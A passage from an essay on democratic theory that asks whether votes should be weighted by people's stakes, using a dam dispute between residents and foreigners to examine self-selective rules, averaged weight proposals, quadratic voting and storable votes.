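Economists have studied whether voting rules in general would survive a vote on themselves. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), Semih Koray assumed that people rank voting rules by the options those rules would select. He called a rule self-selective if a group using it to choose among rules would choose to keep it.

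When there are only two options, this test is easy to pass. If two rules lead to different results, everyone who wants the dam supports the rule that would approve it, and everyone else supports the other rule. The sides are the same as in the vote on the dam itself, so under a rule that treats both options alike, the same side must win both votes.

With three options, a rule can vote itself out. Suppose that nine people are choosing between a high dam, a low dam and no dam:

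| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | High dam | Low dam | No dam |
| Three | Low dam | No dam | High dam |
| Two | No dam | Low dam | High dam |

Under plurality voting, the high dam wins with four votes. In a run-off between the two leading options, the low dam wins by 5 to 4. Suppose the nine use plurality voting to choose between these two rules. The five who prefer the low dam to the high one vote for the run-off, so plurality voting loses. Koray proved that, with three or more options, any rule that uses only people's rankings, treats all options alike and follows unanimous preferences will sometimes reject itself in this way, unless one person dictates every result.

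Weighting by stakes avoids Koray's theorem because it compares people's gains and losses as well as using their rankings. If the weights are right for every pair of options, the weighted majority picks the option with the largest total. No other rule can lead to an option that beats it, so the rule always selects itself. But this doesn't show that the weights are right. A rule that counts a foreigner's unit as a fifth of a resident's also ranks options by a total and always selects itself. So does a rule that counts one resident's interests and ignores those of the other nine people. A group that votes to keep its weights may therefore have the right ones, or only ones that favour some people over others.

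Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied a related property in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, a society chooses between the status quo and a change, and a voting rule sets how many votes the change needs. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule would win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it. Some societies have no self-stable rule, so Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule.

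A separate amendment rule makes weights more secure without making them more accurate. If changing a foreigner's weight takes eight of the ten votes, the seven residents can't lower a weight of 10, and the three foreigners can't raise a weight of 2. The rule protects whichever weight somebody wrote into the constitution first. If a change takes only six votes, the residents can lower a weight of 10, but the foreigners still can't raise a weight of 2.

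### Being right and having authority

Arrhenius rejects Whelan's assumption that a democratic vote has to settle whom a decision affects. In his view, who is affected depends on a theory of which interests matter and an analysis of how each option would change them. Both may be hard to work out, but they are matters of evidence and argument. He compares them with the question of what makes a life go well, which no utilitarian has proposed to settle by asking which answer would maximise well-being. He would decide which majority a law needs, or which voting system to use, in much the same way.

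Arrhenius's answer depends on distinguishing democracy as an ideal, which concerns the fair distribution of power, from democracy as a method of making decisions. Elections, councils and referendums are methods, and people can judge them by how closely they approach the ideal. Arrhenius thinks majority voting isn't flawed just because it can't determine who should vote, since nobody expects a method to supply its own justification. The all-affected principle seems to require a new electorate for every decision, which would be unworkable as a method, but this doesn't make it a bad standard for comparing methods.

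He also considers a different regress. If one person's vote will decide a matter that affects her neighbours, the principle seems to give them a say over how she votes, and then a say over how each of them votes on that. He replies first that people have a fundamental interest in controlling their own votes, and second that the further votes would change nothing. Suppose that option A gives the first two of three people 1 unit each and the third nothing, while option B gives the third person 1 unit and the others nothing. The first person has the deciding vote. If all three vote on how she should use it, they are still choosing between A and B with 1 unit at stake for each person, so each should have the same influence as before.

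The dam works the same way, provided that the weights start out right. At every stage a foreigner has 10 units at stake and a resident has 2, so their weights under the principle don't change from one stage to the next. But if the votes start out equal, they also stay equal at every stage. Arrhenius's second reply shows that the series need not go on forever, but it leaves open whether the ten people should start with weighted or equal votes.

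He would choose the starting point by argument, and there may be a best argument. Suppose an upstream engineer correctly works out that a foreigner's weight should be 10. An official who then counts the foreigners' votes at 2 is making a mistake, but that doesn't give the engineer the right to change the count. A second engineer may be just as sure that the weight should be 4, and voters who can't check the calculations couldn't tell which of the two has authority over them.

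Valentini's chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024) helps to explain the gap by separating the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. If Marc wants to give money to charity, he should compare how effective charities are, and some choices are better than others. But it is his money, so the decision is his, and a friend who knows of a better charity may not take over his bank account. Similarly, a correct measure of stakes settles what weights to use, but not whether the upstream government, the downstream government or anyone else may impose them.

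The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed one way in which good judgement can give someone authority. According to Lefkowitz (2016) in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Raz sets two conditions. People must act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directions than by following their own judgement, and acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. An assessor who reliably judged stakes better than the ten voters might meet the first condition, which is why some people would turn to experts. The second is harder to meet, because people often value having a say in how others treat them.

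Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, doubts that Raz's conditions are enough for rightful authority. His example is George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he is a worse scientist than the committed Nazi who would otherwise take the job. To keep his post, George must treat his superiors' orders as binding, and by doing so he slows the production of weapons. He therefore acts better by obeying, yet nobody would say that the Nazis have rightful authority over him. Lefkowitz separately argues that even if an authority meets Raz's conditions, its subjects need a reliable way to recognise that it does.

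Arrhenius does not claim that his principle gives anyone the right to impose a measure of stakes. He grants that reasonable people will disagree about which effects count, and says one might consider holding a single vote on that question that would apply to all later decisions. Such a vote should involve everyone, which is impossible in practice, so he suggests treating it as an ideal to approximate. It would also need weights, because if everyone had an equal vote, those who usually have little at stake might choose a measure that left out the heavy losses of a few.

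### Weights from a theory of justice

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights depend on a theory of justice, and Angell and Huseby object that nobody has voted on that theory. They think that if any decision has to be collective, it is the choice of principles for distributing advantages. Taking that choice away from people undermines their autonomy, even if they agree with the result. Someone who already believes in giving priority to the worse off still loses the chance to help decide whether her society should follow that belief.

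Angell and Huseby consider the reply that the scheme might apply only where everyone agrees about justice. They answer, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that people who agreed about justice would have little left to vote on. That goes too far, because the ten people could agree that a lost livelihood matters five times as much as cheaper electricity and still not know which of them would lose a livelihood. But neighbouring states rarely agree in this way, so the reply doesn't help much with the dam.

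The objection also creates a problem for Angell and Huseby. If the ten people should choose the theory of justice together, somebody has to decide how much each vote counts in that choice. Suppose that one theory says states may discount harm to foreigners, so that a foreigner's weight is 2, and another forbids it, so that his weight is 10. If everyone votes in their own interest, the first theory wins by 7 to 3 when votes are equal, and the second wins by 30 to 14 when votes are weighted by stakes. A debate about justice might change people's minds before they voted, but they would still have to choose between weights of 2 and 10 to count the votes.

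Angell and Huseby also keep some questions from being put to a vote. They hold that a majority should not be able to override individual rights, and they base voting weights on autonomy, a value that some people would rank below equality or welfare. Any scheme has to take some value as given before anyone votes. If this is an objection to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, it is also an objection to weights based on autonomy and to equal votes.

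They also object that weighting votes by stakes can make results worse from one election to the next. Suppose a disadvantaged man sincerely holds a mistaken view of justice and uses his extra weight to elect a president who shares it. Her policies leave him worse off, so he gets even more weight at the next election, which makes her more likely to win again. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula does raise his weight in this way if the options still differ for him by as much as before. Their theorem excludes this spiral by assuming that people vote for whatever serves their interests. If people often misjudge their interests, results could still get worse even if an assessor kept correcting the weights.

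### Equal votes as the default

If nobody has the authority to impose unequal weights, equal ones may seem a natural fallback. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed one of the fullest defences of equality, and parts of it suggest why equal votes might be a special starting point. In Lefkowitz's summary, Christiano argues that cognitive bias affects people's judgement of what others need, so everyone has an interest in being able to correct other people's mistakes. People also have an interest in feeling at home in their society and in having their fellow citizens recognise them as equals.

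Christiano thinks it matters that people can see that their society treats them as equals. Citizens often disagree about whether a law is just. If each of them had an equal say in making it, those who lost the vote have some reason to believe that the others honestly tried to consider everyone's interests. By obeying a law they dislike, they publicly treat their fellow citizens as equals. Christiano calls authority that depends on good results more "tenuous" because people dispute what the results will be.

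This argument seems to apply strongly to voting weights. A foreigner can check that his vote counted once, but he can't easily check whether his weight should have been 10 or 12, and he has good reason to suspect an upstream official who tells him it is 4. She may sincerely believe that figure, because she knows what the dam would do for her own town but has never seen the river below it. Equal votes don't depend on her estimate, so a government has no weights to skew in its own favour.

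But equal votes can also be publicly unfair. When the dam passes by 7 to 3, the foreigners can see that their votes counted once each, but also that people who stood to gain a little overruled people who stood to lose a great deal. Nobody needs to know the exact stakes to see this. The bias that makes the official's estimate unreliable also affects the seven residents, who decide without any estimate of the stakes.

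Christiano thinks that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues they decide together. Oxford University Press' *Global Democracy* (2019), a case study for students, sets out the same argument against a world assembly in which each of about 6,500 members would represent a million people. Within a modern state, nearly all of a person's fundamental interests depend on shared decisions, so large stakes in some decisions can balance small stakes in others, as in Goodin's defence of equal votes. Stakes do not balance out in this way across the world. International trade makes up perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others, so people in the second group have far more at stake in trade rules. Regional blocs might also become permanent minorities, although some groups that are minorities everywhere might gain by combining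 across borders.

Christiano goes further in his replies to his critics. Because states have very different stakes in international decisions, he thinks the usual equal methods are inappropriate and "power ought to be proportionate to stakes". He therefore can't recommend equal votes as a default for the dam, where no other decision offsets the foreigners' larger stakes.

Christiano prefers negotiated agreement between states to votes at the world level. A state may refuse a proposal if it has reasonable grounds and offers an alternative, but it may not refuse simply to avoid its share of the work on goals that all states must pursue, such as peace or a stable climate. He also requires negotiations to be fair, meaning that states have equal bargaining power, or at least power in proportion to their population and major stakes. In the dam example, the upstream side has the larger population,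 by 7 to 3, and the downstream side has the larger stakes, by 30 to 14, so someone has to decide how to combine the two. Someone also has to judge whether a refusal is reasonable. Christiano gives this task to the community of states, whose members would need votes or some other way to settle their differences.

Lefkowitz thinks that Christiano's argument from unequal stakes overlooks the more basic question of whether people in different states need common rules at all. If they can treat each other justly by leaving each other alone, they are free to choose whether to make rules together, and nobody wrongs them by not giving them a joint vote. He does accept a duty to obey certain basic international rules, including those about who is responsible for pollution that crosses a border. On this view, the foreigners' strongest claim may be that the upstream state shouldn't ruin their river without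 their consent, whatever weight their votes would have. The ten people would then not need to vote on weights, but the two states would still have to agree on how much harm counts as ruin.

In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini draws the opposite lesson from unequal stakes. According to Lefkowitz, Valentini replies to Christiano that a legitimate democracy can give people a say in proportion to their stakes. She argues that Bangladeshis have more at stake than British people in climate policy, and disabled people more than others in laws about access to public spaces.

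Lefkowitz disputes both examples. He accepts that Bangladeshis may have a greater interest in a lower peak temperature, but says that everyone has a large and roughly equal interest in the question of what the peak should be. He also assumes that everyone has an equal interest in access to public spaces, so he would give disabled people a larger say only if an equal vote has persistently failed to correct other people's biases.

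The disagreement is partly about what a stake is. For Lefkowitz, it is a person's interest in the subject of a law, whereas under the proportionality principle it is how much the available options differ for her. A wheelchair user and her neighbour may both need to enter the town hall, but the choice between ramps and steps makes a much larger difference to the wheelchair user. If stakes depend on the subject of a decision, whoever describes that subject could set the weights. The upstream government, for example, could justify equal votes without measuring anyone's loss if it could describe the dam as a decision about "the use of the river", in which everyone has an equal interest.

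Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, argues that Christiano's condition of equal stakes is biased towards existing states. If equal stakes determine who belongs to a democracy, then borders and institutions have already helped to determine the answer, because they tied some people's lives together and kept others apart. The residents share schools, taxes and courts with each other, but only a river with the foreigners. Álvarez also considers a more demanding reading, on which people have a duty to build institutions that would make stakes more equal. In the meantime, he argues, democracies are designed to protect their own voters' interests, and voters overlook or even reward the neglect of outsiders.

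Christiano agrees that wealthy democracies have failed foreigners badly, but he doubts that this is inevitable. He points out that people protested against the Vietnam War, and that citizens of wealthy states generally agree that they owe aid to poor ones. Both examples support the hope that three of the seven residents might vote against their own interests, but they are weaker evidence that residents would do so regularly. Christiano admits that most wealthy countries give less aid than their accepted target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

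Another reason to start from equal votes is that unequal ones might turn people into social superiors and inferiors. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that every citizen is entitled to the same number of votes, and Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say. Bengtson replies that people whose votes have different weights can still relate to each other as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, as long as the difference reflects their stakes. Giving white people extra votes would express contempt for everyone else, but giving extra weight to someone who may lose her home isn't a judgment of her worth or intelligence, and she may have less weight than her neighbours on the next decision. Bengtson doesn't need to settle whether stakes should measure self-interest or give priority to the worse off, because people sometimes have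 unequal stakes on any plausible measure. He also thinks unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones.

If Bengtson is right, a foreigner with a weight of 10 does not rank above a resident with a weight of 2. A more worrying inequality could arise between the voters and the assessor. If an upstream ministry sets the foreigners' weight by decree, it has a power over them that they don't have over it, even if it chooses exactly 10, because it could choose 4 next time. The same inequality arises with equal votes if the upstream state alone decides that the foreigners may vote.

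### When the regress does harm

Some of these regresses and circles are harmless. People can always ask for a further reason to prefer one measure of stakes over another, but they can ask the same about any belief, and they can accept a good answer without first holding a vote. Miller raised another apparent circle in 2009. If a decision affects people only when it leaves them better or worse off than they are now, nobody can say who should vote until the result is known. Suppose one policy gives group X 10 units and takes 10 from group Y, while the other gives X 5 units and leaves Y as it is. Group Y seems to be affected only if the first policy wins. Arrhenius answers that Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, because a stake is the difference between the options. The foreigners likewise have a stake in the dam even if nobody builds it.

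The harmful regress arises if a vote has authority only when an earlier vote with authority fixed the voters and their weights. A first vote could not meet this requirement, so no later vote could either. Arrhenius notes that if a principle needed democratic approval before anyone could justifiably adopt it, nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a country that lacked it. It is more reasonable to drop the requirement and let the first set of weights get its authority another way, perhaps from a treaty or from being fair enough to begin with and open to revision.

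Leaving weights open to revision helps only if people would revise bad ones. The seven residents would approve a weight of 2 every time they were asked, so their approval is no evidence that it is correct. People are more likely to revise bad weights if they choose one rule for many decisions in which different people have the large stakes. Suppose that, as well as the dam, the upstream state plans seven quarries, one next to each resident's house. Each quarry would make that resident 20 units worse off and give the other nine people 1 unit each.

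| Rule for all eight decisions | What gets built | Each resident | Each foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Seven quarries and the dam | −12 | −3 |
| Votes weighted by stakes | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With equal votes, each quarry passes by 9 to 1. A resident loses 20 units from her own quarry, and gains 6 from the others and 2 from the dam. When votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, each quarry fails by 20 to 9. All ten people are therefore better off with weighting, and would choose it unanimously whether the first vote counted them equally or by stakes. A regress over who sets the weights does no harm when every reasonable starting point leads to the same rule.

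But the residents could do even better with a third rule, which weights their own votes by stakes and gives the foreigners no vote. All the quarries would then fail by 20 to 6, the dam would pass by 14 to 0, and each resident would gain 2 units while each foreigner lost 10. In an equal vote of all ten people, this rule would beat weighting everyone's votes by 7 to 3. The foreigners are safe only if something prevents the majority from adopting a rule that singles them out, and the seven residents would vote against that protection too.

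## Can the affected people set the weights themselves?

People could choose their own voting weights without a majority vote. They could average everyone's proposals, so that a minority has some influence on the weights even when most people disagree with it. Or each person could show how much she has at stake by giving up something, such as money or influence over other decisions, in return for more votes. Neither method needs an official assessor, but both still compare people's stakes in ways that are easy to miss.

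### Averaging everyone's proposals

Heyd and Segal (2002), in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, propose a vote in two rounds. In the first round, everyone proposes how much weight each category of people should have on the issue, and each category receives the average of the weights proposed for it. In the second, people vote on the issue with those weights. The weights in each proposal must average 1 across the population, so raising one category's weight means lowering another's. On abortion, for example, if lay women and lay men each make up 45 per cent of the population and the clergy 10 per cent, a voter might propose 4/3 for lay women, 2/3 for lay men and 1 for the clergy.

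The method is meant for moral disputes, where the usual ways of measuring how strongly people prefer something don't work. Someone who supports both abortion rights and free expression may not know which gambles between them she would accept, and may refuse to put a price on either. Heyd and Segal therefore compare how much weight other people think each person's view deserves, rather than how strongly each person feels.

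They support the method with two theorems. One is about a single voter's proposal. Suppose she can rank every possible group of people by how much she would like that group to decide for everyone, and her ranking is consistent in certain ways. For instance, if she prefers one group to another, she must still prefer it when both are halved without changing their make-up. Her ranking then works as if she had given each category of people a fixed weight and always preferred the group with the larger total weight. If the weights must average 1, only one set fits her ranking.

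The other theorem gives a reason for society to average the proposals. It assumes that who makes which proposal doesn't matter, and that if everyone doubled the weight they proposed for a category, society would double that category's final weight. The final weights must also average 1, and only averaging the proposals meets all the conditions. Using the median (middle) proposal for each category would satisfy the two assumptions, but with three or more categories the medians might not average 1. The proofs require at least four categories, although Heyd and Segal's own examples have two or three.

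In one of these examples, 20 per cent of the population support a measure and 80 per cent oppose it. All the supporters and a quarter of the opponents, together 40 per cent of the population, propose a weight of 5 for each supporter and 0 for each opponent. The other 60 per cent propose 2.4 and 0.65. Averaging the proposals gives each supporter a weight of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.44 and each opponent a weight of 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. "Yes" wins by 0.2 × 3.44, or about 0.69, to 0.8 × 0.39, or about 0.31.

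A single round would give a different result, even if people took the same views about weights into account. Suppose everyone votes for the side that would win under the weights she thinks right. The 40 per cent vote "Yes". The 60 per cent vote "No", because under their weights the opponents win by 0.52 to 0.48, so "No" wins by 60 to 40. Averaging reverses this result because the 40 per cent propose much more lopsided weights than the 60 per cent.

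In the dam example, suppose the residents propose a weight of 1 for everyone, while the foreigners propose 2.5 for each foreigner and about 0.357 for each resident. If the ten proposals count equally, a foreigner's weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.5, or 1.45, and a resident's is about 0.81. The dam passes by 5.65 to 4.35. If the proposals count in proportion to stakes, a foreigner's weight rises to about 2.02, and the dam fails by 6.07 to 3.93. So somebody still has to decide how much each proposal counts, as in any other vote on the weights.

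Averaging helps the foreigners more than a majority vote on the weights, which would leave each of them with a weight of 1. Accurate weights, scaled to average 1, are about 2.27 for a foreigner and 0.45 for a resident. If two of the seven residents proposed these weights, the dam would fail by 5.11 to 4.89, even if both then voted for it.

But averaging also rewards exaggeration:

| Residents propose | Foreigners propose | If proposals count equally | If proposals count by stakes |
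|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 2.5 for foreigners, 0.357 for residents | Passes by 5.65 to 4.35 | Fails by 6.07 to 3.93 |
| 1 for everyone | 3.33 for foreigners, 0 for residents | Fails by 5.1 to 4.9 | Fails by 7.77 to 2.23 |
| 0 for foreigners, 1.43 for residents | 3.33 for foreigners, 0 for residents | Passes by 7 to 3 | Fails by 6.82 to 3.18 |

The foreigners can win by proposing no weight for the residents. If the residents likewise propose no weight for the foreigners, the result is 7 to 3, the same as if the ten had skipped the first round and voted with equal weights.

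Organisations that average people's proposals face this problem in practice. Optimism, a blockchain network, holds votes to divide money among projects that have already done useful work. According to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), it used the average of voters' allocations in its second round of funding and versions of the median in the next two. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) points out that voters can manipulate an average with extreme values. Medians resist this better, but they wouldn't help the foreigners, because the median of the ten proposals is whatever the seven residents want.

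Heyd and Segal mostly set strategic voting aside, because they are describing an ideal and not proposing an electoral reform. They forbid negative weights, which removes the most obvious temptation to vote strategically, but they admit some temptation remains. They also say two rounds make no sense for market-like decisions, in which people choose what would satisfy them most and expect others to do the same. If the residents care only about cheap electricity, the decision about the dam is of this kind.

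They also set aside the question of who is a member of society. The upstream state could therefore adopt their method and still keep the foreigners out of both rounds by saying that foreigners aren't members. Although the method can remove a member's say by assigning a weight of zero, it can't give a say to somebody outside the group.

Even within the group, the averages don't measure stakes alone. Heyd and Segal expect some voters to give extra weight to people who know more, such as researchers in a vote on animal experiments. Somebody also has to sort people into categories, and Heyd and Segal acknowledge that this could lead to stigma and profiling.

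Voters could avoid the categories by weighing the stakes themselves. Tanasoca (2025) suggests in *Proportionality in its place* that each citizen should make a claim based partly on her own interests, and also act as an adjudicator who weighs everyone's claims in proportion to how much the decision affects them. Each citizen then casts one equal vote. If three of the seven residents weighed the claims accurately, they would vote against the dam, and it would fail by 6 to 4. If only two did, the vote would be tied. This approach needs no official weights, but it doesn't protect the foreigners from residents who think only of themselves, or who try to be fair but misjudge what the river is worth downstream.

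### Paying for votes

The Spartan assembly voted by shouting, and judges in a closed building nearby decided which shout was loudest. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, note that this let people express how strongly they felt, so an intense minority could outshout a lukewarm majority. But people can easily shout louder than their feelings warrant, or claim to have more at stake than they do. Economists have therefore looked for ways to make people pay for what they claim.

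Simply selling votes doesn't work. Suppose votes cost $1 each and every vote raises the buyer's side's chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who would gain $1,000 from a project expects to gain $10 from each vote, so she buys many. Someone who would lose $50 expects each vote to save him only 50 cents, so he buys none. The one supporter therefore wins even if a hundred people would lose $50 each, or $5,000 in total.

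Quadratic voting solves this problem by making each additional vote cost more than the one before. A voter pays the square of the number of votes she buys, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The side with more votes wins, and everyone receives an equal share of the money paid. Weyl had already proposed the method, and he and Posner had founded a company to sell it.

Suppose that winning is worth u dollars to a voter, and that each vote she buys raises her chance of winning by p. If she buys v votes, she gains puv on average and pays v². Each extra vote adds the same amount to her expected gain, but its cost keeps rising. She does best when

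v = pu/2

If p is the same for everyone, a person with twice as much to gain buys twice as many votes. Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If the cost were the cube of the number of votes, she would buy √(pu/3) votes, so someone with a hundred times as much to gain would buy only ten times as many.

Posner and Weyl illustrate the method with thirty people in three groups of ten, who all think that each vote changes the chance of winning by 1 per cent:

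| What each member stands to gain or lose | Votes each | Payment each | Refund each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $1,600 | 8 for | $64 | $28 |
| Loss of $800 | 4 against | $16 | $28 |
| Loss of $400 | 2 against | $4 | $28 |

The project wins by 80 votes to 60. This is the better result, since the total gain is $16,000 and the total loss is $12,000. With equal votes, the project would have lost by 20 to 10.

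The method works best in large groups, because p is roughly the same for everyone only when the group is large. In a small group, a person with unusually strong preferences knows she will buy many votes, so she judges the chance of a close result differently from her neighbours. In Posner and Weyl's simulations, a few dozen voters are almost always enough. Ten are probably too few, so the example now has 700 residents and 300 foreigners, with the same stakes as before.

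Suppose again that the dam would raise each resident's income from $50,000 to $51,000 and cut each foreigner's from $1,000 to $500. With p at 1 per cent, and counting only one year's income, each resident buys 5 votes for $25 and each foreigner buys 2.5 votes for $6.25. For every ten people, there are 35 votes for the dam and 7.5 against, so it passes easily. But if losing $500 lowers a foreigner's welfare by 10 units and gaining $1,000 raises a resident's by 2, a dollar matters ten times as much to the foreigner, which is why he buys fewer votes.

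Quadratic voting with money therefore compares people's stakes by treating a dollar as equally important to everyone. With stakes of 2 and 10, the dam proposal fails only if a dollar matters less than about 2.14 times as much to a foreigner as to a resident. That seems unlikely when the resident earns fifty times as much as the foreigner.

One of Posner and Weyl's replies to the worry about wealth is that the rich could not use the method simply to take money from the poor. Suppose that a law took $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gave $50 to each person in the richest 1 per cent. A rich person would gain $50, so she would buy at most seven votes, which cost $49. There are fifty poor people for every rich one, and they could outvote her by buying half a vote each for 25 cents. But the dam takes away a river, and the foreigners have only a little money to defend it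 with.

They also argue that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, and that charging the square of the number of votes makes it very expensive for one person to outvote many. If a thousand poor people bought one vote each, a rich person would have to spend more than $1 million to beat them. Neither point helps the foreigners, because everyone upstream is richer than they are, wants the dam and belongs to the larger group.

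The refund is a better reply. Everyone in the dam vote would get back about $19.40, so each foreigner would receive about $13 more than they spent on votes. That is little compared with a loss of $500 a year, but under equal votes the dam would pass anyway and the foreigners would get nothing. Posner and Weyl argue that critics should compare their method with existing politics, where the rich already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending.

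They also expect minorities with strong preferences to do better. In 2008, California voters banned same-sex marriage by 52 per cent to 48. Posner and Weyl suppose that the 8 per cent of voters who made up the difference would have paid $6,000 each to ban it, while gay and lesbian voters, about 4 per cent of the population, would have paid $20,000 each to prevent the ban. If each vote changed the chance of winning by a tenth of 1 per cent, each person in the first group would buy 3 votes and each person in the second would buy 10. The smaller group would win by 40 to 24. These figures are guesses, based partly on the average cost of a wedding, and Posner and Weyl concede that the method would not have stopped the ban if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor.

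For readers who still object, they suggest that each vote might cost a share of the voter's income instead of a fixed sum. The dam would then fail by 150 to 14, the same result as when shares of income measure the stakes. This version assumes that 1 per cent of income matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. That is more plausible than treating all dollars alike, but someone still has to make the comparison before the vote.

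None of these prices helps a person who isn't allowed to buy votes. Posner and Weyl accept that quadratic voting would have been useless against Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, because black people there could not vote. The foreigners would have the same problem if the upstream state sold votes only to its own residents.

### Giving everyone the same budget

Posner and Weyl also suggest replacing money with an artificial currency that everyone receives in equal amounts. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes this kind of quadratic voting, in which people spend "voice credits" on the issues they care about and get √v votes on an issue for v credits. Wealth no longer matters, and a person who wants more influence over one issue has to accept less over another.

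Credits show how much a person cares about one issue compared with another, but not how much she cares compared with other people. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to divide between two issues. A person with stakes of 10 and 10 and a person with stakes of 1 and 1 will both spend 50 credits on each issue and get about 7.07 votes on each.

To get the most from her credits, a voter makes her votes on each issue proportional to her stakes, assuming that a vote is equally likely to matter on either. The result for the dam then depends on what else is on the ballot:

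| A resident's stakes | A foreigner's stakes | Votes for the dam | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam 2, other issue 10 | Dam 10, other issue 2 | 13.7 | 29.4 | Fails |
| Dam 2, other issue 2 | Dam 10, other issue 10 | 49.5 | 21.2 | Passes |
| Dam 2, no other issue | Dam 10, no other issue | 70 | 30 | Passes |

Credits work well in the first row, where everyone has the same total stake. In the second row, a foreigner has five times as much at stake as a resident on both issues, but none of that difference shows in the votes because their budgets are equal. In the third row, everyone spends all her credits on the dam, so the votes are equal. An equal budget is a normalisation, because it treats everyone's total stake across the listed issues as equal. Whoever writes the list also has some control over the weights. For instance, the upstream government could weaken the foreigners'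 opposition to the dam by adding a second proposal that would hurt them just as much.

In reply, Posner and Weyl accept that credits bring smaller gains than money would, but think they would still greatly improve on simple majority rule. They also suggest letting people save credits from one election to the next. Saving helps if a person's large and small stakes even out over the years, as Goodin assumes in his defence of equal votes. But it doesn't help a farmer who lives below a series of dams and has a great deal at stake every year.

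Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give another reason to accept a common budget. Such a budget encourages people to be honest about their priorities and prevents anyone from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. They acknowledge that the problem of comparing the strength of different people's preferences has "no fully satisfactory answer", and claim only that their methods can improve on majority voting.

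Casella developed one of these methods, storable votes. Each voter has a stock of votes to divide as she likes among several decisions, with no penalty for concentrating them. In a large electorate, a voter does best to put all her spare votes on the issue that matters most to her. Casella and Sanchez therefore use a simple version, in which each voter has one regular vote on each issue and one bonus vote to add to any issue.

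The theory shows why this should help. Suppose that there are K issues, that a voter's average stake in an issue is m, and that her largest stake is M on average. A bonus vote is worth θ regular votes. In a large electorate whose members' stakes are independent, and where neither side of an issue has an expected advantage, majority voting brings some gain over deciding at random. The bonus vote multiplies that gain by

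(Km + θM) / ((K + θ)m)

Since M is larger than m, the result is always more than 1. With four issues, a bonus vote worth one regular vote, and stakes spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5 and M is 0.8, so the gain is 12 per cent larger than under majority voting.

The theory is less reliable for a small group whose members know what the others want. Suppose the ten people vote on the dam and the seven quarries, and everyone uses her bonus vote where she has the most at stake. Each resident uses hers against her own quarry, which still goes ahead by 9 to 2. The foreigners use theirs against the dam, which still passes by 7 to 6. If a bonus vote were worth two regular votes, the foreigners would stop the dam by 9 to 7. But residents who saw that they couldn't stop their quarries might use their bonus votes to support the dam. If two of them did, the dam would pass by 11 to 9.

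Casella and Sanchez treat a common budget as a practical compromise, but Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, see this equality as the democratic ideal. They argue that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, and they object to dual citizens voting in two countries while other people vote in one. In their view, someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States should have a say in both places, but not more votes in total than someone who owns property only in Australia. Each person should have the same fixed amount of voting power, which she can divide among places and issues according to her stakes.

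If a foreigner has stakes of 10 in the dam and 10 in another issue, he gives half of his quantum to each. A resident with stakes of 2 and 2 also gives half to each, so the dam passes by 3.5 to 1.5. Goodin and Tanasoca think giving more votes to people with more interests conflicts with equality, so they wouldn't count this as a failure of measurement. They compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to pay for. The comparison suits an investor who chose to buy land on two continents better than a farmer born beside a river that someone else wants to dam.

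Angell and Huseby argue that equal quantum fetishizes voting power as a resource and overlooks its purpose. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia, which gives them the same interest in Australia's border and citizenship rules. France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert already has more power than Brita. To equalize their power, Australia would have to give Albert's vote less weight than Brita's, even though its rules affect them equally. Angell and Huseby think this is unfair to Albert, because the point of a vote is to give him some control over decisions that affect his life.

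They also reject the comparison with expensive tastes. They argue that if a decision affects you and not me, your vote on it takes nothing from me, so voting power isn't a scarce resource that we have to share equally across all issues. But this reply doesn't cover decisions that affect both of us, and those are the ones that cause disputes about weights. In the dam vote, for example, any weight the foreigners gain reduces the residents' influence.

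Angell and Huseby admit that the equal quantum has a practical advantage, because it requires less data about people's lives than their own view and may intrude less on privacy. They don't think this is enough to defend Goodin and Tanasoca's position, which is about what democracy should ideally be. But the advantage explains why a government might prefer fixed budgets to an official estimate of everyone's stakes.

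People with little at stake could also give their votes away, as in liquid democracy, where each person may either vote or pass her vote to someone else. In *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, Ade, Michelini and Vigiani model how a person's stakes affect her uncertainty about an issue. They prove that in their model, people with higher stakes have more voting weight under liquid democracy but not under representative democracy. But liquid democracy wouldn't necessarily help the foreigners, because a resident who couldn't be bothered to vote on the dam would probably pass her vote to another resident who wanted it, and the result would still be 7 to 3.

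### Tests with real voters

Storable votes have performed well in the laboratory, where researchers know the true stakes because they set how much each result is worth to each participant. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people spent more votes on decisions that were worth more to them, though not in the exact numbers that were optimal in theory. The total benefit was still very close to the predicted level, so ordinary voters may not need to understand the mathematics.

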